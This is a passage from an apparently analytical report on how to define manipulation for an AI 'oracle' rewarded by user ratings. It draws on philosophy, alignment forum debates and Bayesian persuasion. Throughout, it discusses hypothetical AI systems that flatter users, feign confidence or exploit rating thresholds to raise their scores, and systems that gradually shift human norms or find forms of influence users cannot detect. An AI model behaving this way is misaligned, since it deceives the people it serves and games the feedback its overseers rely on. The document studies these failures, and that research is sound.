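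*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. Susser and colleagues would condemn a psychiatrist's advertisement aimed at people who seem depressed and shown at the times of day when those people probably feel worst, even if everything in it is true, but they would not object to a plain notice with a doctor's contact details on a health website.

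In *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes that manipulation is influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". In *Manipulation*, the book that contains this chapter, he doubts that any single definition, including this one, will cover every case. He also argues for settling what manipulation is before deciding when it is wrong. A doctor might be right to manipulate a patient for the sake of the patient's health.

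Applied to the four routes to a high rating, the definitions give roughly these results, assuming that the oracle uses each route to win the rating:

| Definition | Flattery | Smooth prose | False confidence | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | Manipulative | Manipulative if the user would reject style as a guide to truth | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Barnhill | Manipulative if it causes unearned pride | Manipulative if belief outruns the evidence | Manipulative, and the clearest case | Doubtful, since the user may hold no faulty belief |
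| Susser and colleagues | Only if the user misses its effect | Probably, since people seldom notice it | Manipulative, as a kind of deception | Only if the user doesn't realise the length wore them down |
| Sunstein | Manipulative if it displaces reflection | Unclear, since easy reading also helps reflection | Manipulative if it discourages reflection | Manipulative, and the clearest case |

Smooth prose is a difficult case because good explanations are usually easy to read, and a user may reasonably rate an answer more highly for its clarity. It becomes a problem when the user also takes ease of reading as evidence that the answer is correct.

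### Whether manipulation must be hidden

The table shows how much Susser and colleagues' definition depends on covertness. They have a good reason for requiring it, because persuasion and coercion are both normally open, so secrecy clearly separates manipulation from both. Klenk rejects the requirement but explains in *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) what is lost without it. If an influence is open, it is hard to say what was wrong with it when the person goes along willingly, and it starts to look like coercion when they go along unwillingly.

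Klenk begins his case against the requirement with examples. In one, from Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear", until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, from Moti Gorin, Adams is competing for a promotion with Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. He openly tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and describing the pleasures of drunkenness, and eventually she does. Klenk adds the example of Zaire, an expert in online advertising who recognises that companies are targeting her with baby products as she nears 30. She had no plans for children, but the advertisements still make her doubt that decision.

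Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips and temptations are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. Once people know that someone is trying to influence them, they can take it into account like any other fact. This may be true of many guilt trips, but Adams never tries to hide anything, and Zaire can't stop the influence just by taking it into account.

Klenk also argues, without relying on intuitions about cases, that if manipulation has to be hidden, an act stops being manipulation once the victim notices it. On this view, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's vanity manipulates the buyer only if the buyer doesn't notice the trick, even though the salesman does the same thing either way. The view also shifts responsibility onto victims. Regulators might conclude that they should train people to spot manipulation, which is often politically easier than restraining the companies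 that practise it.

Distinguishing what the manipulator does from what happens to the victim removes much of this difficulty. A user who laughs at an oracle's compliment and checks the facts has received a manipulative answer but hasn't been manipulated. Klenk has some sympathy for this distinction but thinks it can't save the covertness requirement, because the requirement's defenders had already offered it as an account of manipulative behaviour.

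Covertness may still be useful as a warning sign. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that more covertness will on average mean more manipulation, but warns that relying on it can backfire. Researchers still include covertness in their definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward a hidden objective. The study measures shifts in belief to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation can reduce its effects. These shifts can indicate manipulation because the experimenters gave the AI its hidden aim, but outside an experiment, a good explanation would shift beliefs too.

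A critic on an AI safety forum doubts that "covert" has a definite enough meaning for a machine to optimise. The critic argues that anything can appeal to the biases or emotions of the wrong person, so deciding which appeals are covert depends on subjective judgment or social norms. Someone replied that a content recommender may use covert methods without aiming to be covert. If nothing in its training steers it away from them, it may use them whenever they are the easiest way to get reward. The reply explains why the problem would arise but not how to tell which methods are covert.

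### What a user can be aware of

Klenk asks what has to stay hidden for influence to count as manipulation: the outcome it is meant to produce, the psychological mechanism by which it works, or how someone generated it. If hiding how a text was generated is enough, any undisclosed AI writing that influences people would count as manipulation, even if it is dull and accurate.

Disclosing that an AI wrote the text wouldn't help much either. Susser and colleagues think that telling people they are targets of manipulation doesn't neutralise it, because they would also have to understand who is manipulating them, how and why. They add that people stop paying attention to a technology once they are used to it. Neither the users nor the developers of a large language model could fully explain why it produced one sentence rather than another. By that standard every answer is covert, including the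 factorisation of 2^67 − 1.

A more workable standard is whether users understand what changed their minds. Someone who multiplies the two factors knows why they now believe the number isn't prime, just as someone can check a sum without knowing how a calculator works. A flattered user can see the compliment but may not realise that it accounts for half of their enthusiasm. This standard allows good explanations from opaque systems. But it relies on people's ability to trace the causes of their judgments, and it still leaves out Zaire, who traces them well.

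### Influence that doesn't care about reasons

Klenk's own definition of manipulation requires a lack of concern instead of secrecy. A manipulator uses some method to get a person to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method shows that person any reasons there may be for doing so. The manipulator would have used the method even if it showed none. Adams and the advertisers who target Zaire both fit this definition.

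Klenk first called such influence "careless" and later "indifferent", because "careless" suggested that manipulators are lazy. A system that is indifferent in Klenk's sense pursues a particular effect, whether or not it does so by showing people reasons. Armstrong wants a different kind of indifference, in which a system gives no weight to its effects on people's judgment. An oracle that simply maximises its ratings has Klenk's indifference but not Armstrong's. An oracle rewarded for how well users understand an argument has neither. This report uses "careless" for Klenk's idea to avoid confusing the two.

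Klenk's definition of manipulation in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) can include giving people good arguments. He discusses Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she expects them to win her the election. She would switch to something else if it worked better, so Klenk considers her manipulative. Similarly, an oracle that chooses its answers to get high ratings would be manipulative if it offered a sound proof because proofs score well, even though the reader learns something true for a good reason.

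Klenk's definition doesn't require a manipulator to have a mind, because he interprets it in terms of function, much as Pepp and colleagues explain behaviour by its tendency to influence people. He gives the example of software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically adopts the one that sells most. That page may make it tiresome to cancel a subscription, although nobody set out to trick anyone. Klenk's definition covers this case because the software adopts the page for its effect on sales rather than its value in showing customers reasons. A definition based on the intention to trick would miss it.

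To detect carelessness, he suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A difference would be a sign of manipulation. A match would prove little, however, since the politician's speech might be word for word what an honest colleague would have written.

Klenk also admits that "revealing reasons" needs a fuller account, and that the definition may make all generative AI manipulative. In 2021 he was unconcerned that a lot of ordinary selling would count as manipulation, because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. Parents often influence small children this way, and he suspects this is usually fine. But in 2024 he writes that a definition covering all generative AI would be unhelpful, because it would make it harder to distinguish legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. The later view seems right for anyone designing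 an oracle, who needs to know which answers to avoid.

The definition also covers only what the manipulator does. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) treats the victim's side separately and proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it. A reader may therefore receive a careless answer without being manipulated.

### What a formal definition would need

The forum critic who objected to "covert" proposed a definition that avoids both secrecy and motives, based on work by Andrew Critch. It divides the world into a person's inside state H, their perceptions P, their actions A and the environment E. Normally the environment affects the inside only through perception, as when light reaches the brain through the eyes. The definition measures how much information gets in by any other way:

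I(H_{t+1}, A_{t+1}; E_t | H_t, A_t, P_t)

This measure is the information that the environment at time t carries about the person's next inside state and action, beyond what can be learned from their present state, actions and perceptions. If it is zero, all outside influence came in through perception. The critic compares the person to a bacterium, which admits some substances through channels in its membrane but can't keep out something that pierces it.

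The measure doesn't help with written answers. A proof and a compliment both reach the reader through the eyes, so both score zero. One could move the boundary inward, to between seeing the words and deliberating about them. But then someone has to decide which mental processes count as deliberation, and whether the reader is deliberating well.

A formal version of the philosophers' definitions needs the same thing, a model of good reasoning. Write G(θ0, y) for the evaluative state that the user would reach by reasoning well about the answer y, starting from what they already knew and cared about. The change in their evaluation then splits into two parts:

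Δ(y) = [V(y; G(θ0, y)) − V(y; θ0)] + [V(y; θ1) − V(y; G(θ0, y))]

The left bracket is the change that the answer's reasons justify, and the right bracket is the rest of the change. If a compliment raises a rating from 4 to 9 and a user reasoning well would have ignored it, the left bracket is 0 and the right bracket is 5. If a decisive fact has the same effect, the left bracket is 5 and the right bracket is 0. G gives the user limited time and only the facts they already have and those in the answer, unlike the baseline of ideal reflection.

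None of these definitions specifies G. Probability theory provides part of it, a rule for how far evidence should shift a belief. But the ideal reasoner of standard probability theory already knows every consequence of arithmetic, so it would learn nothing from the factorisation. If G were that reasoner, the words "not prime" alone would get about as much credit as a proof. A useful model has to have the user's limits and still reason well within them.

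G also has to allow for shortcuts in reasoning. Klenk points out that people accept what a credible source tells them without much conscious thought, and that this isn't usually manipulation. G must therefore specify how much trust this oracle deserves on this subject, which depends on the oracle's track record as well as its words.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that theories on which manipulation interferes with people's responses to reasons must specify which reasons count, since reasons can be moral or prudential, objective or subjective. Suppose an oracle describes a famine and the user gives away a month's salary. Moral reasons may support the gift while the user's self-interest does not. A developer who builds G around self-interest will classify the description as manipulation, and one who includes moral reasons may classify it as good advice.

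Some philosophers would not expect a formal boundary. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster of features, including exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency and having effects the target doesn't want. No set of these features is both necessary and sufficient, and cases shade gradually from clear manipulation to clear innocence. Developers could still turn such features into a score and train against high values. But they would have to choose how to weight each feature, and an oracle might learn to avoid the listed features while exploiting something not on the list.

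### The job offers by kind of influence

Answer (a) isn't manipulative under the definitions of Wood, Barnhill, Susser and colleagues, and Sunstein, because the cost of commuting is a good reason to rate the advice more highly. Answer (b) gives the same reason, so it shouldn't count as manipulative either. Susser and colleagues might hesitate to agree, because the user doesn't know that the oracle picked the fact to please them, but using a decisive fact doesn't obviously exploit a weakness.

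Under Klenk's definition, answer (b) is manipulative because the oracle chose its fact for the rating, not to reveal reasons to the user. This holds even though the user has reasoned well and may have no complaint about the result. Answer (a) is also manipulative unless the oracle mentioned the commute because it bears on the decision.

The flattery in (c) counts as manipulation under Wood's and Sunstein's definitions, and probably Barnhill's, since having a rare talent is no reason to care less about salary. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, it counts only if the user doesn't notice the compliment's influence. Massimo Renzo, another philosopher who ties manipulation to reasons, would include intentional interference that leads someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason, such as the oracle deliberately flattering a user into the better job.

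The compliment in (c) gives the user nothing to think about except themselves. If the oracle had instead asked how much the extra pay would matter to them in ten years, someone could plausibly defend (c) as an invitation to think again about money, which moral persuasion often is.

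## The case that no neutral definition exists

Every definition so far depends at some point on a judgment that its formula can't supply, such as which baseline to trust, which parts of a user an oracle may change, or what it means to reason well about an answer. Stuart Armstrong and Steven Byrnes both came to suspect that no cleverer definition would avoid this. "Manipulation can't be defined" could mean at least three things, though, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

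- No definition exists, because nothing in the world matches the word well enough.
- No definition is independent of values. People can define manipulation, but only with the help of some view about what matters.
- No definition would survive strong optimisation. A very capable system could satisfy any definition people manage to write down or teach it, and still influence them in ways they meant to exclude.

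A definition can be good without being neutral. A weed is a plant that grows where the gardener doesn't want it, and nobody can apply that definition without knowing what the gardener wants. Even a detailed definition can be evaded, as when accountants find ways around the tax code's definition of income.

### What a good explainer shares with a manipulator

In *How much can value learning be disentangled?* (2019), Armstrong responds to a reader named David, who had said it was reasonable to assume, at least for the sake of discussion, that manipulation could in principle be specified fairly well. Armstrong had once had similar intuitions.

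He begins by explaining why an AI would manipulate anyone. If it needs people to do something, it has a reason to influence their actions. If its goal includes their mental states, it has a reason to influence those directly. Any reasonably friendly AI would have such a goal, since it would at least prefer people to be happy rather than miserable, so even a well-intentioned AI would be tempted to manipulate them.

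Next he imagines a perfectly well-meaning AI that has something important to tell you. It will simplify, especially if it is cleverer than you. It will leave out irrelevant details and some arguably relevant ones, stress whatever helps you follow, and play down whatever would only confuse you. A skilled manipulator does all of this too. A manipulator can also stick to the truth, or even tell the whole truth in a carefully chosen order, so honesty doesn't distinguish the two.

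Armstrong thinks the only remaining difference between manipulation and explanation is whether you end up understanding the situation better. That is hard to measure, and even if designers could measure it, they would be rewarding the AI for producing particular mental states, which he describes as rewarding it for manipulating people. This test also fits poorly with the usual idea of manipulation, which concerns the means rather than the result. He concludes that no boundary separates manipulation from explanation, although explanation does differ from *extreme* manipulation.

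The weak step in the argument is the one from rewarding a mental state to rewarding manipulation. As a commenter pointed out, it would make every teacher a manipulator. Even without that step, the argument shows that nobody can recognise manipulation just from the speaker's techniques or from whether the words are true. This rules out many simple definitions, but not all possible ones. David replied that Armstrong had shown that naive attempts fail, but that it would be very hard to show that every attempt must. He thought it plausible that a definition exists, but also plausible that none does.

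David also doubts that better understanding is enough to rule out manipulation. Suppose someone choosing between two slot machines believes that the first pays 1 on average and the second pays 2, when they actually pay 1/2 and 2/3. Both estimates are too high, but they are in the right order, so this person plays the better machine. Somebody then shows them a long run of genuine results from the second machine only. Their estimate for it falls to about 2/3, which is correct, but their estimate for the first machine is still 1, so they switch to the first and earn about 1/6 less per play, at least until they learn from its results. David would call this manipulation if somebody did it on purpose, even though the victim's beliefs have become more accurate.

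One could answer that the victim was left with a worse understanding of the comparison that mattered. That seems right, but then a measure of understanding has to account for what the person is trying to decide, so it needs some of their aims as an input.

### How much the definition needs to know about values

In the comments, Armstrong mostly defends the claim that no definition is independent of values. When someone remarked that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough, he replied that some groups, most prominently religious ones, regard secular education as indoctrination. His claim was that people use part of their values to tell education from indoctrination. In his experience, greater understanding tends to bring a more individualist outlook and less respect for traditional practices and group identities. He likes those changes, but he can see why people with other values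 would object.

Armstrong describes human beliefs and values as twisted together, and *The Pointers Problem* argues against the strong distinction between them that much research on learning human values assumes. Philosophers of education have a version of the same dispute. In *Is all Influence Immoral?*, Tillson asks whether all attempts to form children's outlook are at least regrettable. He notes that different people define indoctrination by its process, its outcome or the intention behind it. In his view, whether such influence is defensible presumably depends on whether the human condition is basically healthy as it stands. Two people who disagree about that could agree on every fact about a lesson and still disagree about whether the teacher had wronged the class.

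The commenter who had brought up teachers still hoped for a neutral rule. An AI could share whichever facts the listener would find most surprising, or whichever would be worth most to them given a rough model of their beliefs and preferences. The commenter also suggested defining explanation and allowing only that, much as security engineers find it safer to list the programs that may run than the ones that may not. Armstrong agreed that explanation can probably be defined, but he wasn't confident that "explanation with no manipulation" can be. Someone else observed that nobody has time to learn every truth, so the true beliefs a person holds are either random or reflect some set of goals.

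The commenter's rule is neutral in one useful sense, because it relies on the user's preferences and not the designer's. But an answer can change those preferences, so the designer again has to choose a baseline, and that choice isn't neutral.

Armstrong thinks the same problem affects attempts to build "low-impact" AI, which should get things done without changing the world much. Whatever the AI does, someone can invent a utility function, a scoring of outcomes, on which that action is the most drastic one available. A critic objected that the same argument would show that no AI is friendly. The critic thought that a broad set of simple goals, such as staying switched on or seeing blue pixels, would be enough to measure impact without putting human values in by hand. Armstrong replied that, in his experience, people need some of their values to say which utility functions are reasonable.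 Similarly, he says a definition of manipulation can't be "fully value agnostic" but doesn't need a complete account of human values. This view is much more hopeful than the view that no boundary exists, because developers can learn some of what people value without learning everything.

### Tracing an action back to somebody's will

Byrnes published *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* on 11 May 2026. In it, he looked for what he and others call a "True Name" for manipulation, meaning a definition robust enough to build into a very capable system. He ended up guessing that none exists, or at least none that would help.

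His argument starts from how people explain behaviour. We often treat our own feelings as properties of things, as when we say birthdays are exciting. When we do this with surprise, some things, such as animals, people and even cartoon characters, seem unpredictable in themselves. If the details of their behaviour surprise us but the end result doesn't, we say they *want* the result. Someone watching a friend drink coffee can't predict each movement of the hand, but can predict that the coffee will reach the mouth.

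We apply the same idea to ourselves. Each of us seems to have a self that wants things and acts to get them, without anything causing those wants. When someone points out a cause, the action feels less like our own. A person who learns that they are hungry because their empty stomach released a hormone may feel slightly controlled by the hormone.

On Byrnes's account, we call an action manipulated when we trace its causes back to somebody else's will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we feel that the press came from Bob's will and that Ahmed was only his instrument. We assign blame in the same way. If someone tricks or brainwashes another person into robbing a bank, we hold the manipulator at least partly responsible.

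Human wants have causes, including biology, upbringing and what other people say. If we trace those causes back, we never reach an uncaused will, so the question "Whose will did this action begin with?" has no answer as posed.

This is a good argument that the everyday idea of manipulation contains a mistake, but it gives much less support to the claim that no definition exists. Byrnes compares the everyday idea with intuitive physics, which is also wrong in places, although many of its concepts correspond roughly to exact ones in real physics. He is pessimistic about manipulation because he went through the available replacements and found each one inadequate. He explained in the comments that the discussion of free will was partly meant to make readers take the possibility of failure seriously. He doesn't think we can take manipulation for granted as we do socks, whose existence nobody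 doubts even though mathematicians haven't defined them.

Several commenters offered definitions that don't mention an uncaused will. In one, A manipulates H by telling H falsehoods or half-truths that predictably give H false beliefs, and H acts on those beliefs in a way that furthers A's preferences. Another commenter pointed out that control theory can describe a system as steering towards a target without supposing that anything about it is uncaused. Others defended versions of compatibilism, the view that free will is consistent with our choices having causes. In one version, a person acts most freely when the most important explanation of the action ends in their own psychology rather than in their surroundings or someone else's scheming.

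Byrnes doesn't deny that well-defined ideas overlap with the muddled ones, but he considers it pointless to argue over whether such an idea "really" is the everyday one. He mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended free will in a 1984 book and wondered in a 2015 preface whether he should have told people to abandon the term.

The first of these definitions handles Bob and the button well. Flattery like that in answer (c) is harder, because the user may believe nothing false about the jobs and simply care less about salary afterwards. That new preference is now part of the user's own psychology, so excluding it requires looking at what caused it, and every preference has a cause. Byrnes raises this objection to a formal account of agency that counts something as an agent if its goals are easier to predict than the steps it takes towards them. Someone brainwashed by an AI into loving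 paperclips would still pass that test if they then made ingenious plans to produce paperclips.

### Words of praise and blame

Byrnes adds that "counsel" and "manipulation" partly express approval and disapproval, so people tend to call an interaction counsel if they like it and manipulation if they don't. This fits his account of free will, since people also tend to count the motives they are happy with as their own. People who become skilled at changing what others want generally use the skill fully and think of it as inspiration or leadership. He notes that the famous self-help book *How to Win Friends and Influence People* is not sold as a guide to manipulation.

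If the word "manipulation" partly expresses disapproval, a definition that leaves out values will miss part of its meaning. It will miss only part, because people can say without contradiction, as Sunstein does, that a doctor was right to manipulate a patient. "Cruel" also expresses disapproval, and we can still be wrong about whether someone was cruel.

Byrnes makes a more worrying argument. He expects very capable AI systems to end up with concepts that track the world closely, and he thinks the idea of manipulating someone becomes less coherent the better one can model them. A person balancing a pile of rocks doesn't wonder whether they are letting the pile express itself. They can choose not to think about where the rocks will fall, but that isn't the same as letting the pile express itself. Similarly, a system that could predict people's deepest desires would treat those desires as one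 more thing in the world it can influence.

Byrnes argues that such a system could keep the muddled idea of manipulation, as people do, without being restrained by it. The moon seems to follow us when we walk at night, even to someone who plots lunar trajectories for NASA, but that person gets the trajectories right by not using the intuitive picture. An AI would likewise make its plans with its accurate model of people. If the idea of manipulation exists only in the inaccurate model, it won't restrain those plans.

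However, accurate prediction doesn't have to erase the distinction. An engineer who knows everything about a calculator's circuits can still tell a correct sum from a faulty one. Similarly, a system could predict exactly what would cause a user to accept an answer and still represent the difference between accepting it because of a proof and accepting it because of a compliment. Byrnes's argument does cast doubt on whether a system that learned our idea of manipulation from us would keep using it as it grew more capable, but that is a separate question from whether a definition exists.

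### Parts of a mind that leave each other alone

In the first comment under the essay, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gives the best argument he knows that a True Name does exist. He assumes that a general intelligence solves a problem by splitting it into smaller ones and handing each to another copy of itself. A copy could often do its job faster by overwriting another copy's goal, so that both worked on the same job. If the copies kept doing this, the system would never solve anything complicated. So a working general intelligence of this kind must have some method of stopping its copies from manipulating each other, and Wentworth speculates that different minds would converge on the same method. He admits that the argument is frustrating because it doesn't show what that method is.

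Byrnes replied with an example about a wet sweater. Someone wants to look nice tonight, so they need the sweater dry in ten minutes, but a very hot dryer would shrink it. Byrnes thinks the part of the mind working on drying doesn't delete the goal of looking nice because human minds don't have separate parts in this sense. The larger goal stays active in the background, much as someone examining one corner of a painting still interprets it in light of the rest. Wentworth answered that the real danger is a subgoal taking over attention that other goals need, which happens all the time when people become so absorbed in a task that they forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed that this happens but said that people notice the failure afterwards and learn from it.

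A further comment raises the puzzle without assuming separate parts. A person who needs to buy food will consider tying a string round a finger as a reminder, but won't seriously consider making themselves vomit so that they will be hungrier and buy more. Both are ways of influencing a later self. But minds may not need a concept of manipulation to treat them differently. Another commenter suggests that a mind planning a trip to the shop considers only a short list of options, such as "turn left at the light", and that brainwashing oneself isn't on the list.

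Wentworth had set out a longer version with David Lorell in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025). If a cook cares only about baking one cake, it doesn't matter to them if the oven melts once the cake is done. But if they are fetching cocoa for the cake, they have to avoid smashing the eggs, because the cake needs those too. In a busy restaurant, a sensible chef also considers the other chefs' work, leaving the counters clear and putting the eggs where colleagues will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell propose building an AI whose goals are all instrumental in this way.

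Max Harms objected that the chefs get along because they already share the goal of making the restaurant succeed. Wentworth and Lorell concede that such a chef might happily ruin a taxi driver's day in another city. They hope that most goals need similar resources, so that an AI that avoided using these up would mostly stay out of everyone's way.

Wentworth's argument is also harder to apply to an oracle's users. A part of a larger system has an assigned goal, so whether another part has overwritten that goal is a matter of fact. But nobody assigned the user in the job-offer case the goal of earning a high salary, and the user may be right to reconsider it. The argument therefore counts against the claim that no definition exists, but mainly for agents with fixed jobs. It might be extended to people using an idea from one comment. A reasoner that discovers it can be hacked by strange strings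 of text will fix the weakness, but it will stay open to evidence, alternative explanations and disagreement. Manipulation would then be the kind of influence that a reasoner would block once it found out about it. This resembles Wood's test of whether a person would endorse the way they are choosing, and it may have the same difficulty with people who would wrongly block arguments they dislike.

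### Learning the judgment without defining it

An AI might not need a definition if it could learn human judgments about which interactions are good and which are bad, and avoid the bad ones. Byrnes connects this approach with Paul Christiano's work on approval-directed agents, which Byrnes discusses in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). Such an agent wouldn't lie to its supervisors, because they wouldn't want it to. Byrnes expects people who work on language models to see this approach as the obvious solution. He offers no opinion about language models, since his subject is brain-like AI.

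He worries that the judgments can drift. For example, an AI might follow social norms but also aim to maximize pleasure in the world. It could fill the universe with matter that does nothing except feel pleasure, which almost nobody wants today. Without ever breaking a norm, and perhaps without intending to change any, it might shift the norms gradually until people approved, with each step looking acceptable by the standards of its time.

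One commenter thought users could prevent this kind of influence by telling the AI not to do anything they would consider manipulation and to report borderline cases. An AI fond of pink ponies, for example, might say that it will keep describing possible futures in ways that make ponies sound wonderful, and the user could then allow or forbid this. A second commenter expected the AI to find forms of influence that an outsider would recognise as manipulation but the user, inside the conversation, never would. It might steer the user away from asking the awkward question, or arrange for someone else to ask it. The first commenter replied that this assumes the AI is trying to get around its own standard, and that an AI that really aimed to follow the instruction would use all its intelligence to do so.

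The two commenters disagree about whether the system works for the standard or against it, which matters more than the standard's precision. Training can easily produce a system that works against it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes how reinforcement learning tends to fit a system's motives too closely to the reward, including the reward's mistakes. If human feedback is part of the reward, the system may learn that kidnapping people's families gets positive feedback.

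Byrnes has since become less pessimistic. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which he published in July 2026, contains a dialogue between his inner pessimist and optimist. The pessimist points out that human culture has drifted a long way with hardly any forethought. The optimist replies that a single very capable AI would have forethought, so the side of it that takes pride in treating people well could notice the drift and object. The optimist also argues that a strong enough drive for pleasure crushes every other motive and a weak enough one does nothing, so some setting in between should make the drive useful without letting it take over. The pessimist accepts this, though not as an airtight argument, and adds that nobody knows the right setting. Byrnes concludes that he was wrong to treat the problem as unsolvable in principle, but that an AI could still fail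 this way in practice. The claim that no standard *could* survive strong optimisation is therefore stronger than what Byrnes, its main proponent, now believes.

### A vague boundary with clear cases

Some commenters found Byrnes's tone too hopeless, because some cases are clear even if the boundary is messy. One suggested that consent often separates guidance from manipulation, as when someone asks a therapist or life coach to change how they think. Another replied that plenty of people consent to coaching and later feel that the coach manipulated them. On this view, people who consent are predicting that they will later be glad of the changes, and their consent doesn't cover whatever the coach might do.

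A more detailed proposal treats predictions and preferences differently. An AI can change what a person expects to happen as long as it is honest, but it needs explicit permission to change what they like. The commenter who proposed this enjoys burgers more than salads and would probably let an AI reverse that, but would want it to ask first. By this rule, the fact about commuting in answer (a) only needs to be true, while the compliment in (c) needed permission, which nobody gave. The rule leaves unclear how to classify an answer that changes both predictions and preferences, but it gives sensible results for many ordinary answers, and a developer could start using it without a theory of free will.

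A word can be useful even if its boundary is vague, as "bald" is, though no particular number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. Armstrong's claim that there is no boundary between explanation and manipulation is therefore compatible with the distinction being useful, and he recommends banning some manipulative practices outright. He expects bans to work best on a system of limited ability, because a ban on clear cases leaves the unclear ones open, and a more capable system can find more of them. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI's scruples only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He accepts that this doesn't answer the worry about a system that looks for the nearest option its scruples fail to block.

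Armstrong also suggests reducing what the system has to gain from looking. The closer its values are to those of its users, the less it needs to manipulate them, and the milder the manipulation is likely to be. An oracle whose goal was for the user to take whichever job suited them would gain little from the compliment in (c), while one trained on ratings gains from it whenever it raises the score.

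## Whether an entirely true answer can manipulate

An oracle that never said anything false would avoid many bad answers, but Armstrong argues that it could still manipulate people by choosing what to mention and what to stress. Economists have worked out how far true information can steer someone who reasons perfectly, and psychologists have measured how much factual claims, most of them true, influence ordinary people.

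### A prosecutor who hides nothing

The standard example in economics comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two mistakes equally bad. She therefore convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth is. (At exactly 50% the judge has no preference, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor wants.) The judge and the prosecutor both start out believing the defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty.

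The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation and why.

If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone. If he orders a perfect test, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. His best option is a test that always flags guilty people and also flags innocent people with probability 3/7. In 100 typical cases, it gives these results:

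| Test result | Guilty | Innocent | Total | Judge's belief that the defendant is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| Cleared | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

The judge convicts all 60 flagged people, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty. Nobody has told her anything false, and she has made no error in reasoning. The prosecutor can't flag more than 3/7 of the innocent people, because the judge's belief that a flagged person is guilty would then fall below 50% and she would acquit them all.

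Her beliefs still average out to where they began, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. This is true of anyone who updates correctly on a test they understand. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so any spread of beliefs that averages 30% can be produced by some test. The prosecutor chooses the spread that puts as many cases as possible exactly at the point where the judge starts to convict. If her belief starts at p and she convicts at a higher level t, he can get convictions in a fraction p/t of cases. That is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, for this judge, and 0.3/0.9, or a third, for a judge who requires 90% certainty.

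An investigator who compared the judge's average belief with and without the test would find 30% both times and might conclude that the prosecutor had no influence, even though convictions rose from none to 60 in 100. Requiring a learning process to be unriggable can miss the same kind of influence, because that condition also restricts only an average.

The steering works because the judge's decision jumps at 50%. If she instead set a fine in exact proportion to her belief, the average fine would be the same under every test, so a prosecutor who wanted high fines would gain nothing by choosing one test over another. Something similar should apply to how developers collect evaluations. If users click a thumbs-up once they are sure enough, an oracle has a threshold to aim at, which developers could remove by using a rating that rises steadily with the user's confidence.

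The prosecutor's test gives the judge real information but doesn't improve her verdicts. Without it, she acquitted everyone and was right about the 70 innocent people. With it, she is right about 30 of the 60 people she convicts and all 40 she acquits, which is 70 again. Her 30 errors are now convictions of innocent people instead of acquittals of guilty ones. Her beliefs do become more accurate, since their average squared error, a common measure of how far probabilities are from the truth, falls from 0.21 to 0.15.

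### Is the prosecutor manipulating her?

Kamenica and Gentzkow open with a question about someone who chooses information "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit". The accounts of manipulation disagree about whether "manipulating" is the right word for this.

The result of comparing the judge with a baseline depends on which baseline is used. If the baseline is the verdict she would have reached without a test, the prosecutor has moved her away from it in 60 of 100 cases. Under Harms's version, which compares only values, nothing is wrong, because she wants just verdicts as much as before. If the baseline is what a fully informed judge would believe, the result depends on the defendant. The test moves her closer to the truth about the guilty and the 40 innocent people it clears, but further from the truth about the 30 innocent people it flags.

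The prosecutor looks bad if we judge him by his motive, because he picked the test for its effect on the judge's verdicts. An adviser who was indifferent in Armstrong's sense would have had no reason to prefer that test to a perfect one. The prosecutor looks just as bad if we ask whose aims the verdicts follow. If a defence lawyer chose the investigation instead, the lawyer would order no test, because the judge acquits by default. Convictions would drop from 60 to none, even though the defendants and the judge's aims would be the same.

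Most of the philosophers who focus on the victim's reasoning would say that the prosecutor doesn't manipulate the judge. She reasons in a way she would endorse, her beliefs match the evidence, and nothing is hidden from her, so the definitions of Wood, Barnhill, and Susser and colleagues don't seem to cover the case. Pepp and colleagues would probably agree, because the influence doesn't bypass her reasoning. Klenk would disagree, because the prosecutor would have used the same test whether or not it revealed any reasons to her.

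Someone who doubts that a neutral definition exists would say that these verdicts express different views about what a prosecutor owes a judge. This objection has some merit. Courts tolerate one-sided lawyers partly because the other side can order its own tests, but an oracle's user seldom has a second oracle to argue the opposite case.

### When the judge does not know how the test works

The example depends on the judge understanding the test. Kamenica (2019) makes this part of the definition, limiting Bayesian persuasion to people who know how the information was generated and respond to it rationally. Kamenica and Gentzkow list real situations that come close, such as drug trials in which researchers must register the design in advance, or a soft drink company's public taste test. They also show that the prosecutor could not do better by communicating with a rational judge in any other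 way, so a 60% conviction rate is the most he can get.

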